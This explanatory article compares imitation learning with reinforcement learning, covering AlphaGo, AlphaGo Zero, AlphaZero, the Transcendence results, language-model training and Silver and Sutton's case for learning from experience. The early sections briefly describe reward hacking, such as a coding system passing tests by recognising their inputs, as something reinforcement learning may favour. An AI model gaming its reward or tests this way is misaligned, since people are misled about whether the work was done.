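# Learning from self-play and learning from people: what is lost when AI training leaves human data behind

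## Copying people and learning from results

Developers train AI systems to act in two main ways. In imitation learning, the system learns to predict or reproduce what people did in recorded examples. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. Developers often use one after the other. AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at the board game Go, began by learning from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned with no human input and, as Google DeepMind (2017) reported, became stronger than AlphaGo.

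People now cite that result in arguments about language models, which are also trained first on human examples and then with reinforcement learning. Some researchers think that human data limits AI systems. Others think that it keeps them safe, because a system that copies people mostly does what people would do, and they worry that reinforcement learning removes this protection. The disagreement depends on a few technical ideas.

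### Policies and imitation

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. It gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, takes a Go position and outputs a probability for every legal move (Silver, 2016). Researchers write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy π gives to action a in situation s.

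Imitation learning adjusts the policy until its probabilities fit a record of human choices. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −E[log π(a|s)]

E averages over recorded pairs of a situation s and the action a that a person took there. The loss is low when the policy gave a high probability to what the person did. Suppose that people in some position play one move 70% of the time and another 30%. A policy with exactly those probabilities has a loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A policy that gives the more common move 90% and the other 10% has a loss of 0.76, even if the more common move is better, because the formula does not include how often each move wins. Matching the human frequencies gives the lowest possible loss, so training pushes the policy towards them, human mistakes included.

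Maia, a chess program, is a nearly pure case of learning by copying people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes how the researchers took the neural network design of AlphaZero, a program that had mastered chess by playing itself, and trained it on games between people on the website Lichess. Maia's goal was to predict the move a human would play, whereas chess programs are normally built to find the best move. The researchers trained nine versions, each on players in a narrow band of skill, and each version predicted moves best for players near its own band.

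### Reward and self-play

Reinforcement learning uses a reward, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one, and doesn't need a record of human choices. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, E[r]. In tasks with many steps, the rewards are added together, usually with later ones counting slightly less. AlphaGo was trained first on human games and then by reinforcement learning. Silver describes the new goal as winning games "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy".

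In reinforcement learning, the learner has to produce its own examples. It tries actions according to its current probabilities, receives the rewards, and raises the probability of actions that did better than its average. The method therefore "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning.

In self-play, the learner plays against itself or an earlier version of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. They also list drawbacks, including that it takes a great deal of computing and can settle on a poor strategy. In some games, strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a policy that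 beats its latest version may still lose to an older one. Self-play can also be combined with human data. AlphaGo studied human games before playing against itself, while AlphaGo Zero used self-play from the start.

In Go, a win is exactly what the designers want, but most rewards are only a stand-in for the designers' goal. This leaves room for reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding system might pass its tests by recognising the test inputs, without solving the problem.

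### How language models combine the two

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, nearly all of it written by people. The loss is the cross-entropy above, with the next token in place of the next move. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the resulting base model is generally not yet suited to practical use. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model again learns by imitation, this time from example answers in the desired form. Preference tuning then pushes the model towards answers that score higher with a judge, which is either a person or a model trained to predict people's preferences. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model works on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

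Preference tuning is often a form of reinforcement learning too. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the same objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is the expected reward r(o) of the model's output o. With human feedback, r comes from a neural network trained on human choices between answers. With verifiable rewards, it comes from a rule that compares the output with a reference answer. People still choose the tasks and write the checks, but the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how the model reached its answer. Many developers also add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the starting model's probabilities.

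The proportions are known for at least one model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate versions from every stage of an open model built at the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and two much shorter stages on selected data completed the base model. The larger of the two Olmo models took about 56 days to train, with about 47 spent on the base model and 9 on everything afterwards. But a short stage can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. The large companies disclose less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes pretraining, then post-training, with paid workers choosing between answers.

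Recent base models are a less clean example of human imitation than those of a few years ago. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base-model training, to prepare the model for the training that followed. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 alongside human text, and Anthropic also trains on text from other models. When those older models have already gone through reinforcement learning, a new model that imitates their text copies some of what reinforcement learning taught them.

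### One position, three moves

A small example shows how far the two methods can diverge. In some position of a game, a player can choose between three moves.

| Move | How often people play it | How often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 40% |
| C | never | 80% |

A perfect imitator plays A and B as often as people do, so it wins 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 40% = 47% of the time, the same as the average person. If the same trained policy always plays the most common human move, A, it wins 50% of the time. A reinforcement learner that tries C often enough to learn its value will end up playing C and win 80% of the time.

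The imitator's 47% illustrates a general result. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a perfect imitator of several people who contribute equally to the data never outperforms the best of them. Its policy is the average of theirs, so its expected reward is also the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best person's.

This result does not apply to always playing the most common move, because that works as a majority vote. In a single position it can only tie with a person who already plays A every time, but over several positions it can beat everyone. Suppose three players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one and finds the right move in the other two. Each player is right in two positions, while the majority is right in all three.

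Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in Lichess games by players rated up to a set limit, and gave the networks no information about which players were strong. They then lowered the temperature setting, which made the networks choose the most likely move more often. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, probably because stronger players differ less in their choices, so lowering the temperature removes fewer errors. Similarly, the version of Maia trained on players rated around 1100 had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022).

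In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways besides voting for an imitator to outdo its sources. A model can draw on whichever source knows a subject, as when lawyers write most of the text about law. It can also combine facts that no single source held together. To test voting, the researchers trained a model on 100 simulated experts, each right about only 20% of a set of invented facts, and the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills, as in move C. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues similarly caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

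### Ability and behaviour

The example involves two separate limits. The human ceiling is the idea that a system trained on human examples cannot be more skilled than the people it learned from. The human range of behaviour is the set of actions that people might plausibly take in a situation, whatever their skill. A system that always plays A beats the average player, and the same habit over many positions can beat all of the players. Its moves are still within the human range because people make each of them, whereas playing C is outside that range.

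A system can also leave the range without gaining any ability. If the example included a move D that people never play because it nearly always loses, a program choosing at random at the start of self-play would still play D regularly. Real chess programs also show that matching people's strength is different from matching their behaviour. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened the engine Stockfish by limiting how many moves ahead it could search, the usual way of making it beatable. The weak versions did not play like weak people. For players of almost every level, the strongest version predicted human moves best, although it played far better than they did.

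The range has no sharp boundary. A beginner might plausibly play any one of the moves that the majority would choose, but no beginner plays forty of them in a row without a blunder. So although each of the voting system's moves is within the range, its play over a whole game is already somewhat unlike that of the people it learned from.

Reinforcement learning doesn't leave the range at once either. If it started from a perfect imitator, it would never leave, because C would have a probability of zero and the learner would never try it. Real networks generally keep a little probability on every legal move. Suppose C has 1%, A 69.3% and B 29.7%. The learner then wins 47.3% on average. C does 32.7 points better than that, and A only 2.7. In the simplest form of the method, however, the expected push towards a move is its advantage multiplied by its probability, which gives 1.85 for A and 0.33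 for C. Training therefore first replaces B with A, much as majority voting would. C takes over later, if training runs long enough or the designers make the learner explore more. Until then, reinforcement learning makes the system better at choosing among things people already do.

Whether any of this is dangerous depends on what C is. It may be a good move that nobody had thought of, but in a language model it may be a reward hack. Training would favour either just as strongly, because the learner receives only the reward. Staying within the range of human behaviour doesn't guarantee good conduct, since people also cheat on tests and deceive one another, but other people have long experience of recognising such behaviour. If human data has been keeping AI systems safe, has it done so by limiting their ability or by limiting the range of their behaviour, and which of those limits does reinforcement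 learning remove?

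## From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind built four main versions of AlphaGo between 2015 and 2017. AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016, and AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. All three learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero, presented in October 2017, used no human games and was the strongest of the four. It also had a better network and training method than AlphaGo Lee, and DeepMind's comparisons suggest that these explain much of the difference in strength. AlphaGo Zero's success therefore doesn't prove that human data had held the earlier versions back, although people often take it that way.

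### How the first AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described a program that avoids most of this search by using two neural networks. A policy network picks out the moves worth examining. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to follow every line of play to the end of the game.

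DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict human moves, using 160,000 games between strong players on the KGS Go server, with about 29 million positions. The most accurate version chose the same move as the human player in 57.0% of the positions held back for testing, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group. But this version averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which made it nearly eight times slower. With each network running in the full program, it won only 5% of games against a smaller, faster network that predicted 55.4% of moves. DeepMind used the faster network in matches.

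The researchers then used reinforcement learning. They copied the policy network and had the copy play about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a day of training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network, which had been trained on human games, with neither side using search.

The value network needed self-play because there weren't enough human games. When the researchers trained it on the KGS games, it memorised the results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same winner, so the 29 million KGS positions contained far fewer independent examples. The researchers therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, after which the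 two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Even these games drew on human data, because the human-trained network played the opening moves. The computer then made one move at random, and the reinforcement-trained network played the rest.

During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks through Monte Carlo tree search. It ran many simulations from the current position, each following one line of moves into the future. At every step, a simulation took the move with the highest value of

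Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. P is the probability that the policy network gives to the move. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N(s) is the number that have passed through the position, and c sets how much the program explores. The second part of the formula is large for moves with a high probability and shrinks as simulations try them. When a simulation reached a new position, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a very fast game played to the end by a much simpler policy that was also learned from human games. After the last simulation, AlphaGo played the move that simulations had tried most often.

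The researchers had two policy networks that could supply P, one trained on human games and the other refined by self-play. AlphaGo was stronger with the human-trained network, even though that network was the weaker player on its own. Silver and colleagues wrote that this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. The refined network was still useful, because a value network trained on its games worked better than one based on the human-trained network's play. In the finished program, human examples mostly determined which moves the search examined, and self-play strongly influenced how it rated them.

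The policy network, which was trained on human games, contributed a great deal to AlphaGo's strength. The single-machine version had an Elo rating of 2,890, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Removing the value network lowered the rating to 2,416. Replacing the policy network instead with a simpler policy based on small patterns of stones lowered it to 2,077.

### Move 37

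The version that played Lee Sedol had larger networks, and its value network was trained on games that the whole program, including search, had played against itself. DeepMind repeated this training several times. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), specialists in game-playing programs had thought that a computer would need another decade or more to play Go at grandmaster level.

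The most famous move of the match was the 37th of the second game. AlphaGo placed a stone in a largely open area on the right side, just beneath a single white stone. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but DeepMind quotes him on its *AlphaGo* page as saying that this move changed his mind and that "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

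AlphaGo first learned from human games and still used a human-trained network to guide its search. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016) reports an explanation of the move from David Silver, who led the project. He said that what AlphaGo had learned from self-play overrode the probability given by the human-trained network.

The search formula shows how that can happen. Suppose 100,000 simulations have passed through a fairly even position, half of them through a move to which the policy network gives a probability of 50%. With c = 5, the value DeepMind used against Fan Hui, the exploration term for that move has fallen to about 0.016. For an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the term has grown to about 0.158, ten times as much. A low probability learned from human games therefore delays a move but doesn't rule it out, because the search will try it sooner or later.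 If the evaluations are good, Q rises and more simulations follow.

Lee's best move of the match, the 78th of the fourth game, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by Google's estimate, and it led to his only win. A move with a probability that low can still be within the human range, because the estimate describes what players usually do, and an exceptional player under pressure sometimes does something else. Move 37 is better evidence that learning from people doesn't limit a program to human-level play. AlphaGo started from imitation, kept using what it learned that way, and still beat one of the best players in the world with a move that the commentators took for an error.

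### How AlphaGo Zero trains itself

AlphaGo Zero has one network where AlphaGo had two. For a position s, the network f with parameters θ gives a list of move probabilities p and a single number v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to +1 (a win). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it with random parameters, so at first both outputs were meaningless. Training then repeats four steps:

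1. **Search.** In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations guided by the current best network. It uses no rollouts, only the network's v, except where a simulation reaches the end of a game and the rules settle the result. The visit counts become a new set of move probabilities, π.
2. **Play.** The program draws its move from π and continues until the game ends. The result z is +1 in positions where the eventual winner was to move, and −1 in positions where the loser was.
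3. **Train.** The program samples positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v towards z.
4. **Test.** After every 1,000 training updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of self-play games.

The method works because search looks ahead, which usually makes π a much better guide than p, the network's immediate response. This holds even early in training, since simulations late in a game can reach finished positions and score them correctly without the network. Training the network on π gives it some of the benefit of looking ahead, and the next search starts from that improved network.

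Training minimises this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term, (z − v)², is the squared error in predicting the winner. If v is 0.2 and the player to move wins, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The second term, −π · log p, is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's. Imitation learning uses the same measure, but with a human player's moves in place of the search's probabilities. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and the search, after looking further ahead, gives them 20%, 10% and 70%. The term is then 3.42, and it falls to 0.80 if the network matches the search exactly. In this sense AlphaGo Zero still learns by copying a stronger player, but that player is its own network combined with search.

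The third term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the network's parameters, multiplied by a constant c, which is set at 0.0001 and is unrelated to the c in the search formula. This term discourages large parameters, which reduces the risk that the network fits chance features of particular games.

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn good moves from, so its designers made it explore in two ways. For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, the program picked moves in proportion to their visit counts instead of always taking the most visited one. It also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the search might try any legal move. The search could still reject a move that proved bad.

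Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge about Go that remained in the system:

- the rules, including which moves are legal and when a game ends
- a scoring method, Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives an exact result even when players have not settled the borders of their territory
- the shape of the board, since the network takes a 19 by 19 image as its input
- the symmetry of the game, which allowed the researchers to rotate and reflect positions.

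AlphaGo Zero left out the hand-made inputs of the earlier versions. It also left out a standard restriction that stops Go programs from filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. People still specified the game and designed a learning method suited to it. The network followed a design that had succeeded in image recognition, and the researchers used an automatic procedure to tune the settings of the search. The phrase "without human knowledge" in the paper's title therefore means without human knowledge of how to play well.

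### The results

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million self-play games. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had taken several months to train, after 36 hours. After 72 hours, the researchers played it against the version of AlphaGo Lee that had beaten Lee Sedol, using the time limits of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

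A second run used a network with twice as many layered blocks and played 29 million games over about 40 days. The researchers then held a tournament between the versions, allowing five seconds per move.

| Program | Human games in its training | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
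| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | None | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's network was also tested without search, playing its most probable move each time. It reached a rating of 3,055, not far below AlphaGo Fan with search. The human-trained policy network of 2016 was rated only 1,517 when it played alone. Much of what AlphaGo Zero had worked out through search had therefore become part of the network itself, though search during play still added more than 2,000 points.

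### How much did leaving out human games help?

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the new program was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Its 100–0 result against AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence for this explanation, because the two programs differed in many other ways.

One of these was the design of the network. To measure its effect, the researchers trained four networks on the same two million self-play games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero, so the data could not explain any difference between them. Replacing the old type of network with a residual network, whose connections skip over layers and make deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these gains are about as large as the 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and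 AlphaGo Master. Ratings from separate experiments don't add up exactly, but a gain of that size would let a program win almost every game against a previously equal opponent, with no change in the use of human games.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with supervised learning from human data. In a match of 100 games with two hours for each player, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. The tournament ratings predict nearly the same result. For a rating lead of D points, the expected share of wins is

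1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

and a lead of 327 gives 87%. The ratings came from fast games and the match from slow ones, so AlphaGo Zero's advantage did not depend on a particular time limit.

Even Master and AlphaGo Zero differ in more than their use of human games. Master kept AlphaGo Lee's handmade inputs and rollouts, which AlphaGo Zero dropped. If those held Master back, as Silver and Hassabis imply when they write that dropping them helped performance, human games account for only part of the 327-point gap. Settling the matter would require a program that differed from AlphaGo Zero only in having started with human games, and the paper does not include one.

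It is also unclear how much human data Master used. In a report for the American Go Association on a Go summit in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, Okun wrote that Silver had told an audience there that Master's networks were trained on the self-play games of earlier versions. DeepMind (2017) similarly wrote that AlphaGo had "become its own teacher" since the match with Lee. These accounts are compatible with the later paper if Master's training started from human data, as that paper states, and then continued with self-play. Master may also have picked up human habits indirectly, through the games of earlier versions that had learned from people. In either case, much of its training relied on self-play rather than copying people.

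AlphaGo Lee and Master both began with human games and both beat the best human players, so starting from human games did not limit them to human strength. It may have left Master weaker than a program that started from nothing, but by a few hundred rating points at most, if the comparison is otherwise fair. Master had already made more than three quarters of the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero.

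### Copying people with the same network

The researchers also tested imitation on its own by training a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on the KGS games and giving it the same kind of search. This avoids the difference in architecture that confounds the comparison with AlphaGo Lee. The human-trained network predicted 60.4% of the moves in its test set, better than any earlier program, and was the stronger player at first. AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

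For a fair comparison of how well the networks predicted human moves, the researchers tested them on a separate set of professional games:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network that best predicted professionals' moves was the worst at predicting who would win their games, and predicting the winner is more useful for playing well. This is the paper's clearest evidence that imitation alone limits ability. However, the network trained to imitate people had far fewer games to learn from. The KGS collection that DeepMind used in 2016 held 160,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero produced 4.9 million in three days. Some of AlphaGo Zero's advantage may have come from having more data rather than from generating its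 own. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a program can always play more games, but nobody can get several million more from strong amateurs.

Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play", because it was stronger than a network trained to imitate people but predicted human moves less well. The figures support this only weakly. After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero's first choice matched the professional's in 51.3% of positions, only three points less than the imitation network. The larger, longer-trained AlphaGo Zero network also agreed with professionals more often than the smaller one. However, the match rate doesn't measure how different the other moves were, and a program could agree with people half the time and otherwise play moves that no person would consider. The openings give a better idea of what self-play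 changed.

### Openings and ladders

Go players have developed many joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that give both sides an acceptable result. AlphaGo Zero found many of them without seeing a human game. The researchers tracked when five common joseki, including the small avalanche, first appeared in its self-play and how often the program used each one as training went on.

The corner sequences AlphaGo Zero played most often changed during training. After 10 hours, its most frequent sequence included a move that the researchers described as weak. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Later it favoured a variation of this sequence that professionals had not known.

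The full games changed in a similar way. After three hours of training, the program went greedily after captures, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its play showed the basics of influence, territory, and keeping groups of stones alive. A game from hour 70, which White won by half a point, contains several battles at once and a complicated ko fight, a struggle over a position that the players could otherwise repeat forever.

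Reinforcement learning first moved towards human practice, because many human joseki are good moves and training a program only to win favours them. It departed from human practice later, in particular places. Most of what people knew about Go had evidently come from the game itself and not from habit, which is why a program with no access to people could arrive at the same ideas.

Ladders are among the first things that human Go players learn, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones while the other keeps extending it, forming a zigzag that may run across the whole board. Whether the group escapes depends on what lies at the far end. A human beginner can grasp the repeating pattern from one explanation and then follow it across the board. AlphaGo Zero had to find it through play, which was probably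 hard because the result of such a long sequence becomes clear only at the end.

Earlier versions did not face this problem. Programmers gave the 2016 policy network the outcome of a ladder search as an input, before it learned anything from human games, and Master used the same inputs. Human knowledge entered those programs through their programmers as well as through recorded games, so they did not have to discover what Go teachers already knew about ladders.

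### AlphaZero

In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. They trained a separate network for each game and called the program AlphaZero. The loop of search and training stayed the same, as did the loss, but several details changed:

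- Chess games can end in a draw, so the network predicts the expected result, with 0 for a draw, instead of the chance of winning.
- Chess and shogi lack the symmetry of Go, so the researchers stopped rotating and reflecting positions, even when they trained AlphaZero on Go.
- One network is updated continuously and always produces the next games. It doesn't have to beat an earlier version first.
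- The settings are the same for all three games, apart from the amount of exploration noise, which depends on how many legal moves a game usually offers.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs in the world, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, the computer shogi champion, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40, without using the board's symmetry, one of the few pieces of human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had relied on.

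Stockfish used an evaluation function that human experts had refined by hand, and it examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. As in the 100–0 match, the two programs differed in far more than their use of human knowledge. But the chess results repeat the pattern of the Go openings. AlphaZero discovered all of the 12 most popular human openings on its own and played each one frequently during training.

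AlphaZero could learn these games from scratch because their rules supply everything self-play training needs. The program can calculate the exact position that follows any move and determine with certainty who won at the end of a game. In their account of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues described the approach as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", meaning games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the whole position.

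## The case for leaving human data behind

Most of the work people want from AI lacks the exact rules that let AlphaZero teach itself board games. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, think that learning from experience can succeed there too. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predicted that AI agents will soon learn mostly from data they generate by acting in the world, and that this data will eventually far exceed the human data used in today's systems.

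Their argument about ability holds for some kinds of knowledge, but an imitator can outdo any single person in more ways than they acknowledge. Their plan for keeping such agents safe is less developed, and it depends on people noticing problems in time.

### The limits of human data

According to Silver and Sutton, reinforcement learning produced agents that mastered Go, poker and several video games, but it did not progress from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems. Language models can handle open-ended problems because human text contains examples of almost every kind of task. But when the field turned to language models, they say, it largely gave up agents that discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton want to combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's capacity for discovery.

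"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that useful human data is running out. It says developers have used most of the data that can still improve a strong system, or soon will, especially in mathematics, coding and science. It also says that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing", but gives no measurements. That claim is now hard to test because developers rarely rely on supervised learning alone and already add text from other models to the human text.

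Silver and Sutton expect any fixed recipe for making such synthetic data to fall behind as the system improves. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed went further in a podcast interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), where Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed argued that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. For example, to train a drone to navigate by echolocation, a developer would first have to hire experts to work out what the training data should look like. The interviewer replied that several self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that their engineers must keep repairing the simulation when it fails to match the road, and that an agent should make those repairs from its own experience. His argument is weaker in mathematics and programming, where a program can check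 many answers, and it would also be weaker if AI systems learned to judge training data themselves.

More human data would still leave out whatever nobody has discovered. Silver and Sutton imagine training an agent on the reasoning and expert answers of earlier periods. With data from 1,000 years ago, it might explain a physical problem in religious terms, and with data from 300 years ago, it might explain the problem in Newtonian terms. People moved past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their theories to fit the results, which an agent that only imitates cannot do.

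Their main example of an agent that went beyond human data is AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, using a program that checks each step. AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can greatly extend human data, but it doesn't show that a system should do without human data, since it started from those human proofs.

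Silver and Sutton also criticise rewards that come from human judgement. In preference tuning, a person usually rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. If the raters don't recognise a good idea, the system learns to avoid it. Professional commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, so a program trained on their ratings would have learned not to play it. Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which measure what an action led to. A person can still supply the measurement. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted is giving a grounded reward, but an expert who scores the recipe by reading it is not.

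### Learning without a simulator

The agents Silver and Sutton describe would learn continuously over months or years, whereas a chatbot usually handles one short conversation at a time. They would operate computers, run experiments and read sensors as well as exchange text with users. A health assistant, for example, could track someone's sleep, activity and diet through a wearable device and learn which advice improved them. Silver and Sutton also expect such agents to find more efficient ways of reasoning than human language.

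Learning from experience is harder when feedback is slow. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, but a health assistant might need a month to find out whether its advice worked. At that rate, a million trials with one user, run one after another, would take more than 83,000 years. The agent could learn from many users at once, but some experiments, such as drug trials, would remain slow and expensive.

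Silver and Sutton's answer is a world model, a learned prediction of what each action will lead to. The agent tries out plans in the model and corrects the model when reality turns out differently. The rules of a board game already provide a perfect model, but elsewhere the agent has to learn one. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody in the field has yet learned a model and planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed this to models built on concepts the agent has discovered for itself. The narrower claim is easier to defend because MuZero, a program Silver helped build at DeepMind in 2019, is a counterexample to the broader one. It learned its own model of Atari and board games and planned with it. The step the essay most depends on is still largely untested, though, because games are much simpler than a person's health or a chemistry laboratory.

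### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men now run companies based on these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors put in $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. It was Europe's largest seed round (the first major investment in a new company). By September Silver had hired six senior colleagues with the title of cofounder, four of them from DeepMind.

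Ineffable takes the more extreme position on human data. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Ineffable's investor Sequoia, describes a "superlearner" that will have no pretraining and will discover everything through its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual advances. In *The Superlearner*, Index Ventures, another investor, expects the system to rediscover language, science and mathematics on the way to surpassing them. AlphaGo Zero had far less to do, because its designers gave it the rules and a way to score each game. Three of the new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which began by imitating human players and went on to reach grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II.

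Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 after leaving Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company. Sequoia invested in Oak Lab too, leading a funding round with Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners. Javed announced the round in November but did not give the amount, BetaKit reported in *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026).

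Sutton's main complaint about language models is that they stop learning once they are in use. He and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. Whatever an agent has learned is therefore a rough approximation, which it must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (BetaKit, 2026) reported that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, trained on positions from its latest 500,000 games.

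Learning from one example at a time usually damages what a network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In ordinary training, each weight w changes by

Δw = −α · g

where g measures how the error would change with that weight, and α, the step size, is usually set by one schedule for the whole network. Oak Lab wants every weight to have its own α and to learn it. Most weights would then barely move when a new example arrives, and only the relevant ones would change much. Sutton also wants the network to keep adding new units with random weights and to retain the useful ones, because a standard network has random variation only at the start and gradually uses it up.

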